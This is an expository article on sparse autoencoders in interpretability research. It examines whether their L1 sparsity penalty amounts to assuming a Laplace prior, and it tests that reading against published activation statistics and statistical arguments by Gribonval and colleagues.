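# Does the L1 penalty in sparse autoencoders imply a Laplace prior, and do the activations follow one?

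## Sparse autoencoders, the L1 penalty and the Laplace distribution

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a combination of many features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to look for human-readable concepts inside models. Many SAEs are trained with an L1 penalty, a training term proportional to the total size of the feature activations. In Bayesian statistics, the same penalty results from assuming that the unknown quantities follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. *Priors in Time* (2025) and *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) both explicitly interpret the SAE penalty this way. Whether everyone who uses the penalty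 must accept this interpretation is a separate question from whether the measured activations of trained SAEs look Laplace.

### What the autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector x of n numbers for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small open models, including Pythia-70M, where n is 512. The individual entries of x tend to be hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A possible cause is superposition, in which the network represents more than n features by giving each one its own direction in the n-dimensional space. These directions overlap,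 but this does little harm as long as few features occur on the same token.

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It has M hidden units, the latents, and M is normally well above n. Bricken and colleagues started from 512 neurons and trained SAEs with anything from 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion vectors, though most of their analysis concerns one run with 4,096. The computation is short:

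f = ReLU(W(x − c) + a)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector c from x, multiplies the result by a matrix W of learned weights, adds an offset to each latent, and applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This gives f, a list of M numbers that are the activations of the latents on that token. None is negative and most are exactly zero. The decoder then multiplies f by the matrix D and adds c back. The M columns of D form the dictionary, one direction per latent. If only latents 7 and 300 are active, at 2.0 and 0.5, the reconstruction x̂ is twice column 7 plus half of column 300 plus c.

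Leaving c out for brevity, training looks for the W, D and offsets that minimise the average over many tokens of

‖x − Df‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The squared distance ‖x − Df‖² measures how far the reconstruction is from the original vector. The penalty λ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the activations multiplied by λ, a weight that the researcher picks; a larger λ gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. People care about the number of active latents, the L0 count, rather than this sum. But Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that gradient descent cannot optimise the count directly because it is not differentiable, so researchers penalise the L1 sum instead. They also hold every column of D at length one. Without that constraint, training could halve all the activations and double all the columns, which would halve the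 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

In the simplest case, x is a single positive number and the dictionary has one entry, equal to 1. The loss is (x − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = x − λ/2 if x exceeds λ/2, and at f = 0 otherwise. The L1 penalty therefore sets the activation to exactly zero when x is small and otherwise makes it λ/2 less than x, a bias known as shrinkage. In an example that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use, λ = 1 and x = 1, so the best activation is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. A squared penalty λf² would instead give f = x/(1 + λ), which scales every value down and sets none to zero.

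Suppose that x is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a coefficient, plus noise. The true coefficients are unobserved, and the activations in f are estimates of them. A prior describes the distribution of the coefficients, but a histogram of a trained SAE's output shows the distribution of the activations.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Suppose a coefficient can only be 0, 1 or 2. The prior is the probability we give each value before looking at a given token, here 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A noisy measurement then reads 1. The likelihood is the probability of that reading given each possible value, say 0.2 if the coefficient is 0, 0.6 if it is 1, and 0.2 if it is 2. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives 0.14, 0.12 and 0.02, and dividing each by their sum, 0.28, gives the posterior probabilities 0.50, 0.43 and 0.07.

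The MAP (maximum a posteriori) estimate is the value with the highest posterior probability, here 0, even though the instrument read 1. The posterior mean is the average over the posterior, here 0.57. The coefficient cannot actually equal 0.57, but guessing 0.57 gives the smallest expected squared error, about 0.39, compared with 0.71 for guessing 0. Sparse methods use the MAP estimate because they aim for a representation with many features at exactly zero, as *Representation Learning*, a review of the field by Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), explains. For continuous quantities, densities replace probabilities and the arithmetic is otherwise the same.

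### Heavier and lighter tails

The Laplace distribution has density exp(−|z|/b)/(2b), where the scale b is also the mean of |z|. Its non-negative half, rescaled to total probability one, is the exponential distribution with mean b. Since activations are never negative, the exponential is the right comparison for a latent's active magnitudes, meaning its positive activations across tokens.

The Laplace and Gaussian distributions both belong to the exponential power family, whose densities are proportional to exp(−|z/s|^θ), where s is a scale and θ a shape. Setting θ = 1 gives the Laplace and θ = 2 gives the Gaussian. When θ is below 1, the density has a sharper peak at zero than the Laplace and falls more slowly far from zero. To compare shapes fairly, we measure each distribution in units of its mean magnitude, which is b for a Laplace with scale b, about 0.80 standard deviations for the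 Gaussian, and 6s for θ = 0.5.

| Shape | Below a tenth of the mean | Beyond 5 times the mean | Beyond 10 times the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (θ = 2) | 6.4% | 0.0066% (1 in 15,000) | about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Laplace (θ = 1) | 9.5% | 0.67% (1 in 148) | 0.0045% (1 in 22,000) |
| θ = 0.5 | 18% | 2.7% (1 in 37) | 0.38% (1 in 264) |

The Laplace entries are e⁻⁵ and e⁻¹⁰, because each additional multiple of the mean divides the remaining share by e, about 2.72. For θ = 0.5, the share beyond five means is (1 + √30)e^(−√30), four times the Laplace share, and beyond ten means the ratio is more than eighty. The Gaussian share is about a hundredth of the Laplace share beyond five means and effectively zero beyond ten. "Heavier tails than Laplace" means a pattern like the bottom row. That row also has the most values close to zero, because a distribution with a few very large values must have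 many small ones to keep the same mean.

### Goodness-of-fit tests

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a stated distribution. The null hypothesis is that it did. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true.

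The table can be used for a crude test that counts how many active magnitudes exceed five times their known mean. For 1,000 magnitudes from an exponential distribution, the count averages 6.7 and reaches 12 or more in only about 4% of samples, so a test at the usual 5% level rejects the exponential when the count is at least 12. If the true shape were θ = 0.5, the count would average 27 and the test would reject more than 99.9% of the time. With only 50 magnitudes, rejecting at a count of 2 or more gives a similar false alarm rate, about 4.5%, but detects θ = 0.5 only 39% of the time. A latent that passes the test on 50 tokens may therefore still be far from exponential.

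### From sparse coding to language models

The loss predates its use on language models. In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) modelled patches of natural photographs as weighted sums of learned basis functions, minimising squared reconstruction error plus a cost on the weights. They tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −e^(−x²) as the cost and got qualitatively similar results. They also gave a Bayesian interpretation, in which the squared error comes from the log likelihood and the cost from the log prior. The cost |x| then corresponds to an exponential distribution, and log(1 + x²) to a Cauchy, which has far heavier tails. Their *Nature* letter from the same year, *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, reported 192 basis functions that resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. That result used the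 Cauchy cost, so sparse coding does not require an L1 penalty.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) focuses on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, as in an SAE with M > n. *Learning Nonlinear Overcomplete Representations for Efficient Coding* (Lewicki and Sejnowski, 1997) explicitly puts a Laplace prior on the coefficients of such a code, as part of a probabilistic model.

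Statisticians reached the same penalty through regression. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) wanted a method as stable as shrinking all the coefficients a little and as easy to interpret as dropping most of the predictors. His lasso bounds the sum of the absolute coefficients. On a prostate cancer dataset with eight predictors, it kept three and set the coefficients of the other five to zero. When the predictors are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, the solution is soft thresholding, the rule from the one-latent case above, which shrinks each value by a constant and stops at zero. A short section of the paper derives the lasso as the posterior mode, or MAP estimate, under independent Laplace (also called double-exponential) priors.

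By 2012 Bengio and colleagues had written sparse coding as minimising ‖x − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where W is the dictionary and h is the code. This is the SAE loss in different notation. Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas an SAE's encoder computes f with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE encoder partly because it scales to billions of vectors, and partly because they worried that stronger methods might recover features the language model itself cannot access. Cunningham and colleagues, who trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M with the same form of loss, traced the minimisation problem back to Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper.

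Many newer SAEs have dropped the L1 penalty, largely because of shrinkage. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents on each token and zeroes the rest, to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call TopK a common architecture in recent work. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released an open suite for Google's Gemma 3 models that uses JumpReLU, which passes a value through unchanged if it clears a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The suite's training penalises the L0 count, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

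*D-Scope* (2026) compares L1, TopK and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders on image-generating diffusion transformers. On unprocessed inputs at layer 2, the L1 version explained 99.22% of the variance with an average of 93 active latents, compared with 99.97% with 64 for TopK and 99.93% with 51 for JumpReLU. These results make L1 hard to recommend for reconstruction, but people still train with it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used ReLU and a penalty on the mean activation, which is L1 up to a constant factor, to turn 768-dimensional image-patch vectors into 8,192 latents.

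The shape of the activation distribution matters whichever variant produced it. Researchers commonly interpret a latent by reading the tokens on which it is most active, as Peng and colleagues describe, so they base its label on the tail of the distribution. How far those tokens are from the latent's typical behaviour depends on how heavy the tail is. Replacing L1 with TopK or JumpReLU also doesn't remove the assumptions about coefficients, since both can be read as non-Laplace priors.

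## How an L1 penalty becomes a Laplace prior

The Laplace interpretation follows from Bayes' rule once we assume a model of where each vector x comes from. The model treats x as a weighted sum of dictionary columns plus noise:

x = Dz + ε

Here z holds the M unobserved coefficients, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each of the n entries of x. The coefficients are independent, and each has a Laplace distribution with scale b. Under these assumptions, the most probable z for a given x minimises the SAE loss.

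### From Bayes' rule to the training loss

The dictionary D stays fixed throughout. Given z, the Gaussian noise makes the likelihood of x

p(x | z) = (2πσ²)^(−n/2) · exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / (2σ²))

The prior is a product of M Laplace densities. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the prior depends on z only through the sum of absolute values:

p(z) = (2b)^(−M) · exp(−‖z‖₁ / b)

The posterior density is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. Taking its logarithm and changing the sign gives

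−log p(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / (2σ²) + ‖z‖₁ / b + constant

where the constant collects everything that does not involve z. The MAP estimate minimises this expression. Multiplying it by 2σ² leaves the minimum in the same place, so the MAP estimate also minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + (2σ²/b)‖z‖₁

This is the SAE loss with λ = 2σ²/b. Noisier data and smaller typical coefficients both require a larger λ. λ determines only the ratio of σ² to b, so you need an estimate of σ² to find b.

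Suppose σ² = 0.5 and b = 1, which gives λ = 1, and x is the single number 1 with a one-entry dictionary equal to 1. The posterior is then proportional to exp(−(1 − z)² − |z|). This expression is 0.37 at both z = 0 and z = 1, and it peaks at 0.47 at z = 0.5. The SAE loss is the exponent with its sign changed, so it is 1 at z = 0 and z = 1, and 0.75 at z = 0.5.

A ReLU encoder never outputs a negative number, so the matching prior for an SAE is the exponential, with density exp(−z/b)/b for z ≥ 0. On that range, it differs from the Laplace density only by a constant factor. The prior mean of every coefficient is b = 2σ²/λ. The two-sided Laplace applies to classical sparse coding. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman et al., 2026) points out that coefficients there can have either sign, so one dictionary column can represent two opposite directions.

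*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, November 2025) applies this reading to SAEs. Its appendix derives a prior for the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, in which all M latents on a token are independent draws from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ν. The paper does not connect ν to λ or σ², and it keeps the two-sided Laplace even though ReLU rules out negative activations. Neither choice affects the paper's main argument, which is about independence, but this version of the prior does not predict how large the activations should be.

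In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) give the derivation line by line for a general sparsity penalty and call SAE training amortised MAP inference. "Amortised" means that a single trained encoder replaces the separate optimisation that sparse coding runs for each x. The encoder may not find the best z. The amortisation gap is the loss at the encoder's output minus the lowest loss that any z could achieve with the same dictionary. Whenever the gap is above zero, the activations only approximate the MAP estimate.

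Papers put the constants in different places, so the conversion from a published λ to b depends on the paper. Wieciech and colleagues halve the squared error in the sparse coding loss, so their λ equals σ²/b. In the derivation by Mencattini and colleagues, λ is 1/b. Their training code averages the squared error over the 768 entries of each vector instead of summing it, so their starting L1 weight of 0.01 corresponds to 7.68 in the loss above.

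Girrbach and Akata derive the same loss differently in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*. They model a document's vector as the sum of many small contributions from topics. In the limit, the total strength s of the contributions has a gamma distribution, and the topics' shares of s have a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over proportions that add up to one. If the gamma's shape parameter is 1, s is exponentially distributed, and if all the Dirichlet parameters are 1, every division among topics is equally likely. Each activation is s times a topic's share, so the activations add up to s, and the prior contributes an L1 penalty.

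The topic model's prior differs from M independent exponentials. With independent exponentials of mean b, the total strength averages Mb, whereas in the topic model it averages b regardless of the number of latents. The losses agree because Girrbach and Akata maximise the density of the total and the shares rather than the density of the activations, and changing variables can move a density's peak. Their derivation also relies on a large gamma shape parameter to justify one step, then sets that parameter to 1 to obtain the L1 penalty. It is therefore better evidence that the loss is compatible with a topic model than that the loss implies one.

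### What fixes the units of b

The scale b is meaningful only once we fix the lengths of the dictionary columns. A coefficient that averages 0.08 on a column of length one contributes as much to x as one that averages 0.04 on a column of length two.

Holding every column at length one, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues do, therefore also fixes the units of b. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies L1 sparse autoencoders to neural networks that solve physics equations, rescales the columns to length one after every training step. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Conerly, Templeton and colleagues let the lengths vary but multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its column. The prior then applies to the product, which does not change when a column gets longer and its activation shrinks by the same factor. After training, they move the lengths into the encoder so that the columns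 have length one.

The right λ also depends on the units of x. Multiplying every vector by c multiplies b by c and σ² by c², so λ must be multiplied by c to correspond to the same prior. Anthropic scales its data so that the average vector has length √n, which is meant to give λ the same meaning for models of different sizes. Lubana and colleagues scale theirs to an expected length of 1. For Gemma-2-2B, one of the models they study, n is 2,304 and √n is 48, so λ = 5 under Anthropic's convention is equivalent to about 0.10 under theirs.

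### Soft thresholding and shrinkage

Soft thresholding also follows from the prior. Take one latent and a reading x. For z above zero, the log posterior changes with z at the rate

(x − z)/σ² − 1/b

The first term comes from the likelihood and shrinks as z approaches x, while the second comes from the prior and is constant. They cancel when x − z = σ²/b, which equals λ/2, so the MAP estimate is x − λ/2. If x is below λ/2, the rate is negative for every positive z, so the maximum is at zero.

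Other priors shrink estimates differently because their log densities have different slopes. The table keeps σ² = 0.5 and compares the Laplace prior with b = 1, a Gaussian prior of the same variance, and the Cauchy prior that gives Olshausen and Field's log(1 + x²) penalty.

| Prior | MAP estimate for a reading of 0.4 | For a reading of 1 | For a reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 0 | 0.50 | 9.5 |
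| Gaussian | 0.32 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| Cauchy | 0.20 | 0.57 | 9.9 |

The Gaussian prior removes a fifth of every reading, so it subtracts the most from the largest ones. The Cauchy prior barely changes large readings because its log density flattens at large values. The Laplace prior subtracts 0.5 from readings of both 1 and 10, and it is the only one of the three that reduces small nonzero readings to exactly zero.

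Rajamanoharan and colleagues treat shrinkage as an unwanted bias. Shrinkage would be a sensible correction if the coefficients were exponential with mean b, because small coefficients would then be more common than large ones. A high reading would more often come from a smaller coefficient plus positive noise than from a larger coefficient plus negative noise. For readings far above the threshold, the posterior is very nearly a Gaussian centred on x − λ/2, so subtracting λ/2 also minimises the expected squared error. Calling the subtraction a bias therefore means rejecting the prior, at least for the magnitudes of active features.

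Their gated SAE therefore uses one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active, under an L1 penalty, and another to set their magnitudes without the penalty. They argue that enlarging the activations of an ordinary SAE after training is not enough, because the penalty may also have distorted the directions the SAE learned.

When several latents are active, the amount of shrinkage depends on how their columns overlap. At the exact minimum, the unexplained part of x has a component of λ/2 along every active column. If the active columns are at right angles, each coefficient shrinks by λ/2. With two active columns whose cosine similarity is 0.5, each coefficient shrinks by only λ/3, because each column partly makes up for the shrinkage of the other's coefficient. If their cosine similarity is −0.5, each coefficient shrinks by λ.

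A ReLU encoder can compute the one-latent rule exactly, with a weight of 1 and an offset of −λ/2. With thousands of overlapping columns, the exact solution depends on which other latents are active, so one matrix multiplication followed by ReLU cannot reproduce it in general, which is one source of the amortisation gap.

### What the prior asserts

Taken literally, the prior implies several claims about a model's features, some much stronger than others. Someone can train with the penalty without believing any of them, because the same loss can have other justifications.

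The weakest claim is that each coefficient's magnitude follows an exponential distribution. This is the only claim about the shape of a single latent's distribution, and we can test it with a histogram.

The exponential prior even implies that no coefficient is ever exactly zero, because a continuous distribution gives any single value a probability of zero. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge this about their own continuous prior, whose most probable codes can be sparse although samples from it are not. An SAE's exact zeros come from the MAP estimate and the ReLU.

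Inactive latents can't be treated as merely having very small coefficients drawn from the same exponential distribution as the active ones. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, of which 60 are active on a typical token. If all the coefficients were exponential with mean b, the 60 largest would be roughly those above 5.6b, and together they would hold only 2.4% of the total magnitude. The rest would belong to latents that are inactive in the SAE.

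### One scale for every latent

The loss has a single λ, so every latent has the same prior mean, however common or rare its feature is. As an illustration, let σ² = 0.2 and λ = 5, so that the prior mean is b = 2 × 0.2/5 = 0.08. Suppose the 60 active latents in the imagined SAE have an average activation of 2. The average over all latents, including the zeros, is then 60 × 2/16,384 = 0.0073, about an eleventh of the prior mean.

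We can make the same comparison for real SAEs using Anthropic's 2024 results. The table covers three SAEs, each with 131,072 latents, trained on the residual stream (the vector that each layer reads from and adds to) of a four-layer transformer. Anthropic scales x so that its squared entries average roughly 1, which lets us estimate σ² as the unexplained share of the variance.

| λ | Active latents per token | Mean of the active latents | Unexplained share | Implied b | Mean over all latents |
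|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.37 | 9.5% | 0.095 | 0.00023 |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.58 | 16.3% | 0.065 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 1.44 | 25.5% | 0.051 | 0.00010 |

The prior mean is between 400 and 550 times the observed mean in every row. At λ = 5, the two would match only if σ² were about 0.0004. Noise would then account for 0.04% of the variance, but the SAE fails to explain 16%. The topic-model prior is too low instead. It predicts that all the activations on a token add up to 0.065 on average, but they add up to 19.1.

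The implied b also does not describe the active latents. As λ rises from 2 to 10, b falls by almost half, while the mean active magnitude nearly quadruples. One likely reason is that the stronger penalty turns off the weaker activations and leaves the larger ones.

The mismatch is not surprising, because Anthropic chose λ to give the most useful features for interpretation, not to make 2σ²/λ match the average activation. By January 2025, the training recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used JumpReLU instead of this combination of ReLU and L1. The mismatch is in the prior's scale, not its shape, so each latent's active magnitudes could still be exponential with their own mean.

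### Independence between latents

The prior density is a product over latents, so the coefficients are independent under the prior. Their total magnitude should therefore hardly vary between tokens, even between a comma and a dense technical term. The sum of M independent exponentials, each with mean b, has mean Mb and standard deviation b√M, so with 16,384 latents the standard deviation is 1/128 of the mean, or 0.8%.

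Opposite features also break independence. Wieciech and colleagues give the example of "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", which a ReLU SAE has to represent with two latents because neither can go negative. If the latents work as intended, they are never active together, whereas independent latents sometimes would be. It is hard to say how common such pairs are. When Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs whose latents can take either sign, the share of latents with enough active tokens on both sides to calibrate ranged from 3.9% to 76.7%, depending on the model and the site. But a blinded audit found that the two sides of a latent rarely had opposite meanings that could be named, so many of these latents may combine unrelated features.

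The prior describes the coefficients before we observe x, so correlated activations alone don't refute its assumption that the coefficients are independent. Once we observe x, two overlapping decoder columns can account for the same part of it, so the estimates of their coefficients can be dependent even if the coefficients are independent under the prior.

### Independence between tokens

The strongest assumption in this prior is that the coefficients on one token are independent of those on every other token. This follows because the loss adds up a separate penalty for each token, which makes the prior a product of per-token priors. Lubana and colleagues show that L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all imply this independence. Under such a prior, the number of active features should also have the same distribution at the start of a text as 500 tokens later.

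They tested this on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using text from the Pile, a large collection of documents for training language models. For each token, they projected the model's vector x onto the subspace spanned by the vectors of the preceding tokens. With a context of 500 tokens, the projection retained up to 80% of the variance of x across many texts.

Some of the 80% would arise even without any dependence on the context, because 500 vectors can span 500 directions. In Gemma-2-2B, 500 random directions out of 2,304 would capture about 22% of the variance if it were spread evenly, and more if it were concentrated in a few directions, as it usually is in language models. So the 80% overstates how much the context predicts, and it is more informative when compared with the baseline that Lubana and colleagues plot.

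Two other measurements do not have this problem. The similarity between a token's vector and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier varied with position in the text, whereas it would be the same at every position in a process with fixed statistics. The number of directions in use also grew steadily with position. Lubana and colleagues estimated this number as 1/tr(C²), where C is the average of xxᵀ over the unit-length vectors x at one position. The estimate equals k when the variance is spread evenly over k directions. The growth disappeared when they shuffled the positions within each text.

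All of these measurements use the model's vectors, not the SAE's latents. They are still evidence against the assumed model, because if both the coefficients and the noise were independent across tokens, the vectors would be too. They don't show how much of the dependence comes from the coefficients and how much from the noise. They also don't show the shape of any one latent's distribution, since a latent with exactly exponential magnitudes could still tend to be active on neighbouring tokens.

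Mencattini and colleagues make the corresponding argument for images. They used DINOv2, a vision model that divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches and computes a vector for each. Shuffling the patches does not change an ordinary SAE's loss, so training does not favour a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces. To check whether position matters, they predicted each patch's vector from its neighbours and then from an equal number of random patches in the same image. The neighbours explained more of the variance. Random patches from the same image are a stricter control than patches from unrelated images, because they share whatever all the patches of that image have in common.

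They then replaced the independence assumption with a prior that splits each patch's code into two parts. The prior favours codes in which neighbouring patches have similar first parts and different second parts, with the second part representing local detail. With ReLU, an L1 penalty and about 16 active latents per patch, the new SAE matched human-annotated object classes better than an ordinary SAE. Its best latent for each class reached 55.5% of a supervised classifier's accuracy score, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary SAE. The variance explained fell from 53.7% to 39.1%.

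The new SAE also has a different encoder, so the prior may not account for all of the improvement. In an ablation with TopK, Mencattini and colleagues kept the architecture the same and switched on only the terms that link neighbouring patches. The match with object classes improved in all 14 comparisons, by a median of 6.5 percentage points, while the variance explained fell by a median of 5.5 points.

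## Whether using the penalty commits anyone to the prior

People who call the L1 penalty a Laplace prior may mean that the penalty follows from a Laplace prior by Bayes' rule, that anyone who uses it believes the coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, or that it works best when they do. The derivation above shows only the first. Signal-processing researchers and statisticians, who used the penalty before anyone trained an SAE on a language model, have argued about the other two claims.

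### One penalty, several priors

The MAP estimate and the posterior mean are two ways to reduce a posterior to a single value. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, showed that under Gaussian noise the posterior mean for any prior also minimises squared error plus some penalty. This penalty generally differs from the one that MAP estimation gives for the same prior. Minimising the same loss can therefore give the MAP estimate under one prior and the posterior mean under another.

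Suppose a coefficient is always −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the noise has variance 2. The posterior mean for a reading x is tanh(x/2), which rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and equals 0.46 at x = 1. Minimising (x − z)² + P(z) over z between −1 and 1 gives the same curve if

P(z) = 2(1 + z)ln(1 + z) + 2(1 − z)ln(1 − z) − z²

Someone who saw only this loss and interpreted P as a log prior would infer a density proportional to exp(−P(z)/4). That density covers the interval from −1 to 1 and peaks at zero, but the coefficient is never zero.

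We can find the penalty for any prior the same way. At the posterior mean m, the squared error (x − z)² has slope −2(x − m), so the penalty must have slope 2(x − m) there to cancel it. Since m always rises with x, each m corresponds to exactly one reading x, and these slopes determine the penalty up to a constant.

In *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, Gribonval and Machart (2013) extended the result to x = Dz + ε for any full-rank D, including dictionaries with more columns than x has entries. The matching penalty then depends on D and the noise as well as on the prior. The squared error term doesn't imply Gaussian noise either. In *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, Gribonval and Nikolova (2018) proved that for a single coefficient with Laplace noise, the posterior mean still minimises squared error plus some penalty.

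The L1 penalty never gives a posterior mean when D is invertible. Gribonval and Machart prove this by showing that penalties that match posterior means are smooth, whereas |z| has a corner at zero. An SAE's dictionary is not invertible, because M is larger than n, but a simpler argument works for non-negative coefficients. An average of non-negative values is zero only if all the values are zero. Gaussian noise never rules out a value, so a latent's posterior mean could be zero on one token only if its coefficient were zero on every token. The exact zeros in f therefore can't be posterior means, whatever the prior.

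Even if the coefficients are known to be Laplace, L1 is the wrong penalty when the goal is a small squared error in the coefficients. L1 gives the MAP estimate, but the posterior mean minimizes expected squared error. With σ² = 0.5 and b = 1, the MAP estimates for readings of 0.4 and 1 are 0 and 0.50, while the posterior means are 0.24 and 0.64.

Gribonval and Machart go further and call sparsity-inducing penalties "necessarily suboptimal" in mean squared error when the design is invertible. In the published NeurIPS reviews of their paper, *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, one reviewer objects to this phrase. The reviewer points out that the penalties are suboptimal only if some prior really generated the unknowns, and that a large literature shows L1 does well without that assumption. In their reply, Gribonval and Machart concede that sparse estimators can be optimal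 under other criteria.

### The reverse reading

The L1 penalty can validly be derived from a Laplace prior and MAP estimation. Gribonval and Machart call it an erroneous "reverse reading" to infer from the penalty that the method suits Laplace data. They blame the error on the habit of calling the L1 method "MAP with a Laplacian prior", which suggests that the data should follow a Laplace distribution. In their reply to the reviewers, they recall colleagues arguing that researchers should test an L1 method on Laplace data, or that it is ideally tailored to such data.

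According to Gribonval and Nikolova, the main reason for choosing L1 is that its solutions contain many zeros. Such solutions are useful whenever a few large coefficients approximate the unknown vector well. SAE researchers chose L1 for the same reason, and they didn't need to assume anything about the shape of the coefficient distribution to do so.

Another reviewer thought the argument misleading enough to recommend against accepting the paper as it stood. The L1 solution is the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior, but this reviewer wrote that this "is simply an equality, which has nothing to do with interpretations". MAP estimation is as Bayesian as the posterior mean, but it is optimal for the 0/1 loss, which counts every error as equally bad, however small. Judging a MAP estimate by its squared error therefore tests it on a task it was not designed for.

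In reply, Gribonval and Machart accepted the equality but said that the 0/1 loss can seem unnatural for many tasks. In their view, a researcher makes an assumption about the data only by choosing a penalty and a loss function together. This argument applies well to SAEs, because researchers judge them by reconstruction error, the number of active latents and how interpretable the latents are, not by whether the activations exactly equal the true coefficients. Choosing L1 therefore does not amount to choosing the Laplace prior.

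### Laplace coefficients are not sparse

Gribonval, Cevher and Davies (2011) showed in *Compressible Distributions for High-dimensional Statistics* that vectors of independent Laplace coefficients are a poor match for sparse methods. They call a distribution compressible if a small share of the coefficients in a long vector of independent draws holds nearly all of its magnitude, and the Laplace distribution is not compressible. This counts against the view that using the L1 penalty implies a Laplace prior, because on that view these vectors should be ideal for a sparse method.

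If we measure magnitudes in units of their mean, the largest 1% of Laplace draws are those above ln 100 ≈ 4.6. An exponential tail looks the same from any starting point, so these draws exceed 4.6 by 1 on average, which makes their mean 5.6. They therefore hold 5.6% of the total magnitude. They hold 16% of the energy, which is the sum of the squares, and the largest third of the draws hold 90% of it.

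The table makes the same comparison for other shapes. The last row uses a Pareto-type density with infinite variance, proportional to (1 + |z|/8)^(−2.69). Gribonval and colleagues matched this density by hand to the wavelet coefficients of natural photographs.

| Distribution | Magnitude held by the largest 1% | Energy held by the largest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 3.6% | 8.4% |
| Laplace | 5.6% | 16% |
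| Exponential power, θ = 0.5 | 10% | 35% |
| Pareto-type, photographs | 25% | approaches 100% in long vectors |

In this respect the Laplace distribution is much closer to the Gaussian than to the photographs. Compressibility depends mainly on a distribution's tail, and less on a sharp peak at zero like the Laplace's. Such a peak produces many small coefficients, but together they still make up most of the total unless a few others are very large.

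### When least squares beats sparse methods

Gribonval and colleagues then asked how well one can recover such coefficients from fewer measurements than unknowns. In SAE terms, the dictionary has M random Gaussian columns, x has n entries, and there is no noise. They compared two methods. Plain least squares picks the z with the smallest sum of squares that reproduces x exactly, which normally makes every coefficient nonzero. The sparse method is an idealised oracle that is given the best choice of k and the positions of the k largest coefficients. It fits those coefficients by least squares and sets the rest to zero.

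For long vectors, the squared error of least squares, as a share of the energy of z, is 1 − n/M for any distribution of the coefficients, while the oracle's error depends on the distribution. A larger k leaves out less energy but makes the oracle's fit less stable, because k gets closer to the number of measurements. For Laplace coefficients, the two methods have equal error when n/M is about 0.15. At a ratio of 0.3, the oracle has the lower error, 59% compared with 70% for least squares. At 0.1, least squares has the lower error, 90% compared with 93%.

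This is the counterexample that Gribonval and Machart use against the reverse reading. They say that least squares beats every sparse method when n/M is below 0.15. Gribonval and colleagues more carefully say that the oracle is likely to do better than most sparse methods. The L1 method does much worse than the oracle. In 5,000 simulated problems with 256 Laplace coefficients each, it beat least squares only when n/M was above about 0.65.

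SAEs usually have ratios well below these thresholds. The main SAE of Bricken and colleagues has 512 inputs and 4,096 latents, a ratio of 0.125, and their largest has a ratio of 0.004. Both error formulas depend only on the coefficients' magnitudes, so the break-even point is the same for exponential and two-sided Laplace coefficients. If the coefficients were independent exponential draws and the dictionary were random, least squares would recover them better than the oracle at a ratio of 0.125, with an error of 87.5% compared with the oracle's 89%.

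Both errors are large, and least squares does better only because both methods fail, so the result is no reason to replace an SAE with least squares. It does show that an SAE would have little chance of finding the coefficients in a fully Laplace world, where every latent has an exponential coefficient on every token. The exact threshold may not carry over to SAEs, because their dictionaries are learned rather than random.

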